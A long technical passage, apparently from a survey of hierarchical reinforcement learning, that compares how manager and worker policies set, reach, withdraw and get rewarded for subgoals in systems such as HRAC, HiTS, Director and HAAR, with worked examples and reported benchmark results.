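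HRAC beat HIRO and three other systems in Ant Gather, two versions of Ant Maze, and Key-Chest, a grid world in which the agent gets 1 for picking up a key and 5 for opening a chest with it. In Key-Chest, a random move replaces the agent's choice a quarter of the time. HRAC matched HIRO in a simpler grid maze with frequent rewards. Zhang and colleagues also tried a HAC-style penalty in the manager's reward instead of the term above, but it did worse, which they attribute to its weaker guidance. A penalty in the reward marks a subgoal as bad, whereas the manager can work out from HRAC's formula how to improve the subgoal. In a longer version of the work, *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021), plots of the subgoals in Ant Maze show that HRAC's manager placed far fewer of them inside walls than HIRO's did.

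HRAC's limit reflects the best that any past version of the worker has managed, which may differ from what the current worker can do. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (2024) criticises earlier reachability measures for assessing only one level of the hierarchy, and proposes a measure that accounts for both.

Kreidieh and colleagues had already tied the manager to the current worker's success in 2019. Their manager learns to maximise

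expected task reward + λ × expected subgoal reward of the worker

where λ sets how much the worker's success counts. During training, gradients pass from the worker's reward back through the subgoal to the manager, so the manager can adjust each subgoal towards one that the worker handles better. (The designers of FeUdal Networks had blocked gradients between the levels to keep subgoals from losing their meaning. That danger is smaller here, because the worker's reward still depends on how well it carries out the subgoal.)

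In the wall example, the subgoal (6, 0) gives the worker a total reward of −33 over ten steps, and (3, 0) gives it −3. The agent ends at (3, 0) in both cases, so the task reward is the same. If λ is 0.01, the manager's objective is 0.3 higher with (3, 0), which favors setting the subgoal the agent will actually reach.

Kreidieh and colleagues used this value of λ in Ant Gather, where their system's best average score over ten runs was 4.10, compared with 3.04 for the same hierarchy with λ at zero. In a highway simulation where automated cars were used to smooth out stop-and-go traffic, the corresponding scores were 4,546 and 3,852. The worker's own reward also rose in all the tasks, as expected if the manager was setting subgoals that suited the worker better.

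### Newer repairs: failure and uncertainty

Recent systems judge a subgoal more strictly, by whether the worker reaches it exactly or how reliably the worker's movements end in the same place. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (SSE; Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ends the training episode as soon as the worker fails to reach a subgoal. SSE covers the map with landmarks and uses a shortest-path algorithm to choose a chain of them for the worker to follow to the subgoal. There is no fixed goal interval, so a worker sent to (6, 0) can take 16 steps to go round the wall.

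When the worker fails, the manager's memory receives two records. The first gives the original subgoal a return of zero and marks the episode as over, so the subgoal gets no credit for later reward either. The second replaces the subgoal with the last landmark the worker reached and includes the task reward collected up to that point. For example, if the subgoal was (6, 0) and the worker got stuck after reaching a landmark at (3, 4), the manager would learn that (6, 0) failed but (3, 4) was reachable.

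The system also learns to route the worker around trouble. It multiplies the length of any path into a landmark by five times the failure rate there, whenever that is more than 1. A place where 40% of attempts fail counts as twice as far away, while a rate below 20% changes nothing. (Hwang and colleagues used a factor of ten in one maze.)

SSE had a higher success rate than seven earlier systems across nine tasks with very few rewards, five of them ant mazes. HIRO and HRAC mostly failed. SSE's advantage was clearest when the agent had to do things in order. In AntKeyChest, where an ant has to fetch a key before it goes to the goal, SSE reached a 60% success rate after 1,658 episodes. Its two strongest rivals, NGTE and BEAG, never reached that rate. In a simpler maze with a narrow gap, SSE reached 60% after 432 episodes and NGTE after 725.6, but BEAG was slightly faster than SSE at 425.2.

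The failure records seem to be essential on the hardest task, which has two keys. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the records with an ordinary memory, SSE failed to learn that task at all, even though it still had the map and landmarks for planning routes.

Srivastava and Jerath's system, S3, deals with subgoals that the worker can reach but often doesn't. In their example, the worker can reach both a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction, but is more likely to arrive at the junction. A separate network learns to predict where the worker may end up after ten steps, and the manager loses reward in proportion to how spread out those places are.

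Suppose half of the attempts to reach the doorway end four units farther on than the other half, so the variance is 4. If attempts to reach the junction end half a unit to either side of it, the variance is 0.25. The penalty for the doorway is then 16 times the penalty for the junction.

This measure would not detect the problem in the wall example, because a worker that always presses at (3, 0) is perfectly predictable, so the spread is zero even though every attempt fails. However, S3 is built on HRAC, whose limit on distance can detect this case.

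S3 adds its penalty to HRAC, so comparing the two gives an idea of what the penalty contributes. In Ant Fall, S3 had a 37% success rate and HRAC had 0%. In Ant Push the rates were 18.6% for S3 and 18.0% for HRAC, and in Ant Maze HRAC was slightly ahead, at 83.2% to 82.7%. Srivastava and Jerath explain that in Ant Fall, a small difference in how the ant approaches the block can decide whether the block becomes a bridge. Predictable subgoals matter less in Ant Maze, which mostly involves walking and finding the way.

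All five repairs teach the manager about the worker's limits without teaching the worker what its subgoals are for. HAC's tests, SSE's failure records, and the penalties in HRAC and S3 all go to the manager. Even in Kreidieh and colleagues' system, where the levels are most closely connected, the manager learns from the worker's reward but the worker does not learn from the manager's. If one of these managers still mistakenly set (6, 0) with only ten steps left, a distance-rewarded worker would press against the wall as before.

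HAC's tests are also compatible with Dayan and Hinton's information hiding, which let managers check whether a worker had satisfied its command. Passing gradients through the worker and HIRO's correction both give up part of this information hiding.

### Do the repairs make managers timid?

A manager that loses reward for every failure could learn to set only easy subgoals. The easiest subgoal is the agent's current position, which the worker can satisfy by standing still.

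Kreidieh and colleagues' formula shows how this could happen. In the wall example, the worker gets a distance reward of about −20 for going to the opening at (3, 5) and 0 for standing still. With λ at 0.01, that difference counts for only 0.2, so the manager should still choose the opening if a task reward of 1 lies just beyond it. With λ at 0.1, the difference counts for 2, and the manager would do better to keep the agent where it is. In Ant Gather, Kreidieh and colleagues found that moderate values of λ worked best, while large ones slowed or stopped training.

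HAC provides more direct evidence. In one version, Levy and colleagues penalised the manager for every missed subgoal, including those the worker missed while varying its actions at random. This version did much worse than the normal one. They suggest that it made managers "overly conservative", because random movements are more likely to spoil attempts at distant subgoals than at near ones. The manager then needs a longer series of small subgoals, which takes longer to learn. Switching off the random variation during tests avoids penalising the manager for misses it causes.

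But a nearer subgoal can be just as useful. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a world without randomness, where the agent can get from any state to any other, a perfect worker needs no subgoals beyond its k-step limit. Their proof replaces a distant subgoal with the state k steps along the shortest route to it. Every part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route, so a worker sent to this nearer state can take the same k steps.

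A perfect worker heading for (6, 0) could be at (4, 4) after ten steps, having just passed through the opening. If the manager sets (4, 4) as the subgoal, even the worker with the distance reward will go round the wall. It can reach (3, 4) in seven steps, and over the last three it can either keep pressing against the wall, for a total penalty of 3, or go through the opening, for a penalty of about 2.4. The agent therefore gets past the wall with this more modest subgoal, but stays stuck on the near side when the subgoal is (6, 0).

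The guarantee is much weaker when actions have uncertain results. The 2021 version of the work proves an upper limit on the loss, which simplifies to

loss ≤ μ k R / ( 2(1 − γ)² )

R is the largest possible task reward per step, γ is the manager's discount factor, and μ measures how much the substitution can change the probability of ending up in any given state. If μ is just 1%, k is 10, R is 1 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 500, half of the largest possible return of 1,000. The proof also assumes that the manager's reward depends only on where an interval starts and ends, which is untrue in Ant Gather, where the ant can hit a bomb on the way. In experiments, though, HRAC still beat HIRO on three ant tasks with random noise added to the ant's position at every step.

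Other systems give the worker reachable subgoals while still pursuing distant goals. In the task with two keys, a trained SSE manager needs only three subgoals, one for each key and one for the goal, because the chain of landmarks makes distant places reachable. *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with the final goal and repeatedly replaces it with a nearer target until it finds one that the worker should be able to reach. The agent can then act on that target while keeping the final goal.

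Setting easier subgoals can also be the right response to a weak worker. *SCOPE* (2025) trains an agent to craft items in a text-based game, and its manager learns to set easier subgoals in place of those the worker fails to achieve. When the worker was given a fixed list of achievable subgoals instead of a manager, it succeeded only 24% of the time, because one missed step was enough to ruin the plan.

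Excessive caution is a more serious problem for exploration. If early failures teach a manager to avoid subgoals beyond x = 3, it may never set one there again, even after the worker has learned to use the opening. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that ending episodes on failure "can induce conservatism", and they added a separate exploration policy to counter it. A third of this policy's subgoals are the final goal, a third are the best subgoal known so far, and a third lie in the least explored part of the map. Performance dropped when they removed this policy. Their main manager also continues to choose at least 10% of its subgoals at random, and HAC's manager randomly chooses 20% of the subgoals it isn't testing.

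## What does the worker do when the goal is out of date?

Under strict reward hiding, the worker keeps pursuing an outdated subgoal until its manager replaces it. If the world changes while the worker is pursuing a subgoal, the manager's policy may now favor a better one, but the manager can't issue it until its next turn to choose. If the task itself changes, the manager may keep choosing subgoals that suited the old task, as Dayan and Hinton's managers did after the goal in their maze moved. Letting the manager choose more often shortens the wait, but it doesn't help if the manager would choose the same subgoal again.

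### Eight steps on the old target

Suppose the cart from the earlier example moves at most one mark per step, and the goal interval is ten steps. The cart starts at mark 0. A coin lies at mark 5, so the manager sets mark 5 as the subgoal. After step 2, the coin jumps to mark −3.

1. The cart is at mark 2 when the coin moves, five steps from the coin's new position.
2. In steps 3 to 5, the worker takes the cart on to mark 5.
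3. In steps 6 to 10, the cart stays at mark 5, and the worker earns zero per step, the most that a distance reward allows.
4. After step 10, the manager sets mark −3 as the subgoal. The cart needs eight steps to get there, so it picks up the coin at step 18.

If the manager had set a new subgoal right after step 2, the cart would have reached the coin at step 7. Even if the worker can see the coin move, it still goes to mark 5, because doing so earns it −3 in distance reward over the last eight steps of the interval, while going to the coin and waiting there would earn it −54.

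The length of the wait depends on how long a subgoal stays in force, which varies between systems.

| System | When a subgoal stops applying |
|---|---|
| Dayan and Hinton's maze | When the agent enters a new region at that manager's level |
| FeUdal Networks | Gradually, over about ten steps |
| HIRO | After ten steps |
| HAC | When the worker reaches it or uses up its allotted steps |
| Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies | After eight steps in the main tests |

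HAC's manager would set a new subgoal as soon as the cart reached mark 5, so the cart would have the coin at step 13. In FeUdal Networks, the manager can react at once, but the worker acts on the sum of recent subgoals. If the manager reverses direction and the worker sums the last ten subgoals, the sum points the old way for four more steps, is zero at the fifth, and points the new way from the sixth.

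A manager that chose a new subgoal at every step, without pooling, would eliminate the wait. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this design as typical of hierarchies that learn from recorded experience. It still differs from a flat policy because the worker acts on a nearby subgoal instead of the distant goal. But if the subgoal changes too often, the worker has little time to reach any one subgoal.

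### A manager that had to repeat itself

Ahilan and Dayan encountered this problem in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*. In their main task, a speaker sees the colour of the target landmark but cannot move. A listener can move and sees all the landmarks, but does not know which one is the target. They made the speaker the manager and the listener the worker. The manager's reward depends on the worker's distance from the true target, while the worker's reward depends on its distance from the landmark the manager named, even if that landmark is the wrong one.

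Ahilan and Dayan describe the manager's job as a principal-agent problem, which is the economist's term for the problem of getting someone with different interests to act on your behalf. The manager solves it by defining the worker's reward, which should also make the worker more predictable once it has learned to go where the manager sends it.

Ahilan and Dayan trained the worker alone for the first 10,000 episodes so that the manager would not learn to avoid good subgoals that the worker could not reach yet. The manager still sent messages during this time but did not learn, so it chose among the 12 landmarks more or less uniformly. If it had made a new choice at every step, it would have named the same landmark twice in a row only about one time in 12, and the worker would have had almost no chance of reaching a landmark before its subgoal changed. They made the manager repeat each message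 for eight steps, which allowed at most four different subgoals in a 25-step episode.

The researchers compared the system with two others in which both agents learned from the task reward. In DDPG, each agent learns independently, using its own observations. MADDPG adds a value estimate for each agent, based during training on every agent's observations and actions. After 100,000 episodes with 12 landmarks, the average reward per episode was −7.79 for the feudal system, −15.96 for MADDPG and −19.32 for DDPG. A listener that simply went to the middle of the landmarks scored −19.56. The feudal manager eventually named the correct landmark every time.

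Without repeated messages, the feudal system did only about as well as MADDPG. Repeating each message once improved the feudal system greatly, but repetition did not help MADDPG, whose messages do not define a reward. Pretraining mattered less, since the feudal system beat MADDPG even without it.

The advantage also depended on the size of the task. With three landmarks, MADDPG scored −6.58 and the feudal system −6.63, and MADDPG needed fewer than half as many episodes. With ten listeners and six landmarks, the feudal system scored −8.96 and MADDPG −19.80.

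In another task, three workers had to cover three green landmarks among three blue decoys without colliding. Only the manager could see the colours. The feudal system covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and agents in the other two systems collided more than four times as often. But Ahilan and Dayan acknowledge that their reward hiding was incomplete, because each worker involved in a collision lost 1 point directly, while the manager lost nothing. The workers therefore had their own reason to avoid each other, even though the manager had no direct reason to keep their paths apart.

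The target never moved during an episode in these tests, so they show what a worker gains from a steady subgoal but not what it loses when the target moves while the subgoal stays the same.

### How long should a subgoal last?

Very short intervals worked badly in other experiments too. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (2026) tests a planner that chains subgoals on a simulated pushing task. With the total planning distance held at about 125 steps, the planner succeeded 6% of the time with 25 subgoals of 5 steps each, 48% with 12 subgoals of 10 steps and 96% with 5 subgoals of 25 steps. In *On the benefits of pixel-based hierarchical policies for task generalization* (2024), eight steps was the best interval for two-legged and four-legged walkers, though the hierarchy beat a flat policy at every interval tested. Eight steps is also the default in Director, the system of Hafner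 and colleagues.

Results on the ant tasks are less consistent. Nachum and colleagues (2019) varied how long the agent pursued each subgoal while exploring. The length of this interval made no difference in Ant Maze, but longer intervals tended to help in three tasks with movable blocks. But in *DHRL* (2022), earlier systems got worse on long ant mazes as the interval grew. DHRL did better with longer intervals because it puts a graph between the two levels, which separates the manager's time scale from the worker's.

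*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) compares short and long intervals between subgoal updates in a puzzle-solving neural network. One part of the network sets a direction for another part's internal state, much as in FeUdal Networks. Setting a new direction at every step gave a training loss of 1.674, worse than the 1.640 of a network with no subgoals. Setting one every three steps gave 1.544, and the loss stayed below about 1.59 as the interval increased to eight. Chadha concludes that outdated subgoals do less harm than unstable ones.

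The evidence for this is limited. Over five runs, the average loss at three steps was 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.045, so the advantage over no subgoals is about one standard deviation. The puzzles also stay the same while the network works on them, so a subgoal can become outdated only through the network's own progress. The experiment therefore probably understates the harm from long intervals in a changing world.

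### Subgoals with a deadline

Gürtler, Büchler and Martius (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals*, present HiTS, a system in which the manager chooses a state as the subgoal and the number of steps it lasts. The worker sees a countdown and gets a reward of 1 only if it is at the subgoal when the countdown ends. The manager then chooses a new subgoal, whether or not the worker succeeded. The manager also receives a small penalty for every subgoal, which discourages it from setting a new one at every step.

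Deadlines address a timing problem that arises when the worker improves. Suppose a manager has learned a sequence of subgoals that brings the agent to a moving platform just as the platform arrives. If the worker then learns to move faster, the agent arrives too early and the sequence fails. With a deadline, a faster worker still has to be in place at the specified time.

Gürtler and colleagues tested this in Platforms, a game where the agent has to trigger a platform at the right moment to ride it later. HiTS succeeded about 86% of the time and HAC about 40%. In a game where a robot arm returns a tennis ball to a target area, HiTS succeeded about 40% of the time after 20 million steps, while HAC's early progress faded as its worker became faster.

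They also tried adding clock times to HAC's subgoals, requiring the worker to reach a place at a particular time. This made HAC worse in Platforms. If the worker missed the time, it could no longer achieve the subgoal, but it kept trying until its allotted steps ran out. HiTS avoids this because each subgoal expires at its deadline, but the manager cannot withdraw a subgoal before then. If the manager had given the cart ten steps to reach mark 5, the worker would still have spent eight of them on the old target.

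### Taking a subgoal back

The simplest rule is to withdraw a subgoal whenever another is worth more. Klissarov and colleagues describe a version for options, in which the agent drops an option o in state s if Q(s, o) < V(s). In the cart example, with a discount factor of 0.9, keeping mark 5 after the coin moves is worth about 0.21 to the manager, and switching to mark −3 is worth about 0.66. If the options are fixed and the values are accurate, this rule never lowers the expected return.

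*Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa et al., 2022) adds this kind of check to HiTS. At every step, the manager computes the subgoal it would set now. In one version, it switches to the new subgoal if that subgoal's estimated value is higher by more than half the usual spread of the manager's estimates. In the other, it switches if the new subgoal calls for a sufficiently different speed or direction.

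Letting a manager withdraw subgoals can create a perverse incentive. Many hierarchies discount the manager's future rewards once per subgoal, so the manager could make a future disaster count for less by changing subgoals more often. With a discount factor of 0.9, a disaster 20 steps away would count for 81% of its full penalty if two subgoals filled the time, but only 12% if 20 did. Bortkiewicz and colleagues therefore discount by the number of steps that pass.

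The system was tested in a game where a ship has to pass a drawbridge that opens at step 400, 500 or 600, and in a version of Platforms where platforms freeze at random. With either version of the check, it succeeded considerably more often than plain HiTS. In the drawbridge game, many of the withdrawals came within 100 steps of the bridge starting to open, and the bridge took 63 steps to open far enough for the ship to pass.

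In *Engagement Process*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured more directly the effect of waiting. Their simulated patrol agent visits checkpoints and must handle alarms before they expire. The agent resolved 90.9% of alarms when the upper level could interrupt at any moment, but only 51.5% when the upper level had to wait for the current activity to finish. The agent had the same ways of responding in both cases.

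Reconsidering at every step helps more after training than during it. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, trained HAC in the usual way and then let its manager choose a new subgoal at every step. Success rose from 49.1% to 72.1% on the random AntReacher task, and by two or three percentage points on three others. But in a grid world with options, agents that reconsidered at every step from the start of training did worse than agents that kept to their choices while learning. Liu and Jing explain that keeping to a choice helps an agent explore, while reconsidering often helps it use what it has learned.

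Language-model agents can drop a subgoal too soon or keep it too long. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that writes its subgoals in words and decides at each turn whether to keep the current one. On household tasks in a text-based world, the agent replaced a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of turns and kept one at least eight turns old on 15%. Small training penalties for both habits cut these rates to 7% and 10%, and success rose from 83.3% to 91.4%. Most of the gain seems to come from discouraging early switches. The penalty for old subgoals depends only on their age, though an old subgoal may still be a good one. The agent also learns its actions from the task reward, so the study doesn't test a worker that can't see that reward.

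In robotics, the worker's progress often determines when the manager chooses again. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) finds that detecting when an instruction is complete works better than having the planner predict how long it will take. The system in *Reasoning on Call* (2026) calls its planner when progress stalls, reverses or swings back and forth. Signals like these can reveal that a worker is in difficulty, but they would miss the moved coin, because the cart makes steady progress towards mark 5 and a detector would report success at step 5.

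The check that Bortkiewicz and colleagues use would respond to the coin's move if the manager could see the coin and had learned to follow it. It would not help a manager that had only learned from past reward that mark 5 was a good place to go. If the coin were now always at mark −3, such a manager would still propose mark 5, which would match the current subgoal, so the check would not trigger a switch. Like the managers in the 1993 maze, this manager would first have to learn from the missing task reward that mark 5 was no longer a good subgoal.

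## Does it help to let the worker see the task reward?

A worker that learns from the task reward often learns faster or scores higher on a fixed task, but in some tests it did much worse. The purely feudal version of FeUdal Networks did worse than the full system, and Dilokthanakul and colleagues' agent did very poorly when its worker got no task reward. However, both teams had designed their systems around a worker that received that reward. The worker in the standard version of Hafner and colleagues' Director gets no task reward, and they added it only as a comparison.

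### Director, with and without task reward

Director learns from images, and it trains four parts at the same time:

- A world model compresses what the agent has observed into a state of 1,024 numbers. It learns to predict how each action changes the state and how much task reward follows.
- A goal autoencoder translates between these states and short codes. Each code consists of eight choices among eight options, which allows about 16.8 million codes.
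- The manager picks a code every eight steps, and the autoencoder turns it into a full state, which becomes the subgoal. The manager learns from the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
- The worker chooses the agent's actions and learns only from how similar the agent's next state is to the subgoal.

Director trains its manager and worker on sequences that its world model predicts. The current policies produce these sequences, so Director doesn't need HIRO's correction of old records.

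If g is the subgoal and s′ is the next state, the worker's reward is

rᴵ = (g · s′) / m², where m is the larger of |g| and |s′|

Suppose each state is two numbers and the subgoal is (3, 4), which has length 5. Reaching the subgoal earns 1, and reaching (4, 3) earns 0.96. The state (6, 8) lies in the same direction as the subgoal but is twice as long, so it earns only 0.5, although its ordinary cosine with the subgoal would be 1. When Hafner and colleagues instead used the negative straight-line distance as the reward, as in HIRO, Director did substantially worse.

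They first tested this strict version on tasks with very little reward. In four mazes, a four-legged robot received reward only while it touched the target. In four puzzles, the agent had to step on three to six coloured pads in the right order. Director learned all eight tasks. Dreamer, a flat agent with a similar world model, succeeded only in the smallest maze and sometimes in the three-pad puzzle. Another flat agent, with an exploration bonus, did well on the easier puzzles but failed completely with six pads, so exploration alone does not explain Director's results.

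Hafner and colleagues then compared two versions of the worker on more ordinary tasks, including 55 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks. The strict worker learned many of them but didn't perform as well as Dreamer. The other worker also received task reward, at half the weight of the subgoal reward. It matched Dreamer on the control tasks, beating it on some, and had a higher median score on Atari. The task reward probably helps because it lets the worker fill in useful details that a manager acting every eight steps can't specify. Even so, Hafner and colleagues found the task reward less important for the worker than they had expected.

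Their criticism of earlier systems, that giving the worker task reward makes the manager's contribution unclear, also applies to this second version. Its worker could in principle match Dreamer by ignoring the manager and learning from the task reward, so matching Dreamer does not show that the manager helped. The strict version provides better evidence that the manager helps, because its worker could learn what the task required only through the manager's subgoals.

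But those subgoals can reveal a lot about the task. In Pong, the manager set a subgoal showing a higher score on the screen, and the worker responded by outplaying its opponent. In Crafter, a survival game, the manager set subgoals showing more wood and stone in the inventory. In these cases, subgoal reward is close to task reward. HIRO's subgoals specify only the position and posture of a robot's body, so they could not have conveyed as much about the task. Director's results therefore show that strict reward hiding can work well when subgoals are expressive, but not that it works equally well with simpler ones.

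### Two learners at different speeds

Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much simpler system in which the designer can add any amount of task reward to the worker's reward. The journal *Neurocomputing* published the paper in October 2026. In their Feudal Q-learning, the manager and the worker each keep a table of Q-values:

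Manager: Q(s, g) ← Q(s, g) + β [ R + γᵏ max Q(s′, g′) − Q(s, g) ]

Worker: Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a) ]

For the manager, R is the discounted task reward collected over the k steps of the goal interval, and s′ is the state when that interval ends. For the worker, r is whatever reward the designer chooses, and x combines the state, the subgoal and the number of steps since the manager set the subgoal. Each level can have its own discount factor γ.

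Manenti and Iannelli deal with non-stationarity by making the manager learn more and more slowly relative to the worker. In most of their experiments, α starts at about 0.49 and β at about 0.025, so the worker's corrections are about 19 times as large as the manager's. After half a million updates, α and β are both much smaller, but the worker's corrections are about 48 times as large. The manager's policy then changes slowly enough for the worker to keep adapting to it, so the manager in effect learns about a worker that is already performing as well as it can.

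They prove that both tables stay bounded and converge to their optimal values with probability 1. The main assumptions are as follows:

- There are finitely many states, actions and subgoals, and the rewards are bounded.
- Each level learns from data that its current policy produces, and small changes in the Q-values cause only small changes in the policy.
- Each level keeps trying every choice in every state, but gradually comes to favour the best one.
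- The step sizes α and β shrink at suitable rates, and β shrinks faster.

Another technical condition concerns how the policies behave when Q-values become very large. Carvalho and colleagues' earlier proof covered a worker whose problem did not depend on the manager's policy, but here the manager and worker affect each other.

In this theorem, "optimal" means only that each level does as well as it can on its own reward, given what the other does. Manenti and Iannelli call this a Nash equilibrium. The agent as a whole may still do badly at the task. In the earlier example with three penalty tiles, the worker takes the short route and the manager has no subgoal for steering it round the tiles. The two are at an equilibrium, even though a flat agent would take the detour.

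They also describe the result as a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader (the manager) chooses while taking into account the best response of the follower (the worker). This part of the argument relies on there being only one equilibrium, which is not true of games in general.

The theorem allows any bounded reward for the worker, so it covers both strict reward hiding and mixing in the task reward. It does not show which is better, so Manenti and Iannelli ran experiments to find out.

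### A target in another room

The experiments took place in a small grid with walls, where the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. The manager chooses a tile as the subgoal and earns reward when the agent enters the green target tile. The worker earns reward for reaching the subgoal tile. Episodes last 300 steps.

When the worker received no task reward, the agent's total reward settled at 49 per episode after about 886 episodes. A flat Q-learner eventually reached the same total. Larger manager updates sped up learning, but overly large ones kept the agent from finding the best policy, as the theory had suggested.

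Manenti and Iannelli then added the task reward to the worker's reward with a weight ζ, which was zero in the strict version. Learning was faster with some task reward than with none. This is a fairly clean test because the rest of the system stayed the same. However, it covers only one small grid with one fixed target, where learning skills that suited only that target had little downside.

In the last experiment, the target was moved to a different room. An agent that had already trained on the old target, with a worker that received only subgoal reward, needed about 6,816 episodes to learn the new task, compared with about 8,620 for an agent that started from scratch. The pretrained agent also ended with a higher total reward and varied less between runs.

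The saving of 1,804 episodes excludes the 5,000 episodes of training on the old target. If the agent needed that training anyway, it saved about a fifth of the episodes on the second task. If the training was only preparation for the second task, it took more episodes than it saved.

This supports Dayan and Hinton's argument that a worker's skills can remain useful after the task changes. It does not show that task reward would have made those skills less useful, because Manenti and Iannelli did not report retraining a worker that had received task reward. There is good reason to expect some loss, though, because a worker with a share of the task reward learns to prefer routes past the old target and must unlearn this preference when the target moves.

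### Paying the worker for the manager's success

A designer can also pass the task reward to the worker through the manager's advantage, the measure that trains the manager in FeUdal Networks: how far the return exceeds what the manager expected. For a manager whose choices last k steps, a single interval gives the estimate

A = R + γ V(s′) − V(s)

Here R is the task reward collected during the interval, s is the state at the start and s′ is the state at the end. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presents a system called HAAR, which divides this estimate equally among the worker's steps, so each step earns A/k.

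For example, suppose the goal interval is ten steps, γ is 0.99 and the manager expects a return of 2 from the current state. If the agent collects a reward of 1 and ends in a state worth 3, the advantage is 1 + 2.97 − 2 = 1.97, and the worker receives 0.197 at each step. If it collects nothing and ends in a state worth 1, the advantage is 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, and the worker receives −0.101 at each step.

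This reverses Dayan and Hinton's rule. The worker that was sent to the east door but got out through the north one would now be rewarded, because its manager is better off.

HAAR's manager chooses among six skills that the worker has practised in advance, instead of setting places to reach. The worker learns from a signal based on the task reward, but it cannot observe the task because it observes only the robot's own body. The manager also has a range sensor that detects walls, objects and the target.

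Li and colleagues point out that when both levels learn together, the manager's choices can become meaningless and one skill can take over the whole task. Hiding information from the worker keeps the manager necessary even without reward hiding, because a worker that can't detect the walls or the target can't solve the maze alone.

Li and colleagues prove that improving the worker's reward also improves the task return if one level stays fixed while the other learns, the discount factors are close to 1, and the intervals are not too long. In practice they trained both levels at once, which was about twice as fast and reached the same success rate.

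In two mazes and Ant Gather, HAAR learned faster and got better final results than SNN4HRL, which started with the same skills but kept them fixed. HIRO and HAC did no better than a flat agent in the ant maze, but both methods depend on measuring distances, and the robot did not observe its coordinates. The experiments are therefore good evidence that adapting skills to a task helps, but they do not fairly compare HAAR with workers rewarded for reaching subgoals.

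The adapted skills were not entirely specific to the task they were trained on. When Li and colleagues moved only the trained worker to a mirrored or spiral maze, the agent learned significantly faster than from scratch, although walking and turning are useful in any maze.

### When task reward made the workers worse

*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) extends this idea to teams of agents and tests what happens when the workers also receive task reward. In its system, HiMPo, each worker's reward is its manager's advantage divided by the number of steps the subgoal lasts.

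In one test, ten agents gather resources on a grid. An agent earns reward immediately by consuming a resource, but delivering it to a fixed location extends the episode and gives the agents more time to earn reward. The table shows the average return and standard deviation over eight runs.

| Worker's reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage | 1467 ± 183 | 1221 ± 138 | 1168 ± 155 |
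| Advantage plus task reward | 1682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 |
| Task reward only | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 |

Adding task reward may have helped a little on the easy version, although the results overlap. On the hard version, it cut the return by about two thirds, probably because the immediate reward for consuming resources drew the workers away from delivering them. Marzi and colleagues saw this strategy in every rival system they tested on the hard version.

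In another test, where robots explored an area together, adding task reward to the workers' advantage-based reward made little difference. HiMPo's sub-managers, the middle level, normally receive the top manager's advantage plus the task reward that each of their workers collects. Removing that task reward had a much larger effect, lowering the average return for seven robots from 121 to 67. The top manager's advantage is the same for every subgoal a sub-manager sets during the interval, so it can't distinguish good subgoals from bad ones.

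HAAR has a milder form of this problem. If nine of the worker's steps are useful and the tenth is a mistake, all ten get the same reward, whereas with HIRO's distance reward, a step in the wrong direction immediately lowers the worker's reward. An advantage-based reward is also unreliable until the manager has learned which states are valuable, which is why Li and colleagues gave their worker some skills in advance.

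### Subgoals as advice

Another approach gives the worker the whole task reward and uses the subgoal only to guide its learning, through an extra reward. This technique, called reward shaping, can go wrong. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, how to avoid this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this reward to each step:

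F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose touching the ball has a potential of 1, not touching it has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. Touching the ball gives a reward of 0.9. Letting go one step later gives a reward of −1, which is discounted to −0.9 and cancels the gain. Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, leaving a constant that depends only on the starting state, so shaping doesn't change the best policy. They also proved that no other kind of added reward guarantees this without further assumptions about the environment.

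In a feudal system, the potential could be minus the distance to the subgoal. If the earlier example with three penalty tiles has a task reward of 10 one step beyond the subgoal and a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth about 3.9 and the detour about 4.3. Shaping adds the same amount to both, so the detour remains better however large the potentials are. An ordinary bonus of 2 for reaching the subgoal would make the short route better, much as a large stopping bonus does in Sutton and colleagues' reward-respecting subtasks.

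Because of this guarantee, a worker that has fully learned the task does whatever is best for the task, even if the manager has set a useless subgoal. The worker also has to learn the whole task, which the hierarchy was supposed to make unnecessary. Murphy notes that, for an agent with a separate estimate for every state, shaping is equivalent to starting with Φ as the value estimate. The subgoal therefore gives the worker a head start, but its influence fades as the worker learns the task.

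*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that how much the head start helps depends on the agent's initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, and that simply shifting the potentials can make it help more. Gao and Toni (2015), in *Potential Based Reward Shaping for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, added shaping to Dietterich's MAXQ. The resulting algorithm learned significantly faster with good guidance and could still converge with misleading guidance. Srivastava and Jerath use potential-based shaping in their S3 system to guide the manager, not the worker.

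### Telling the worker what to avoid

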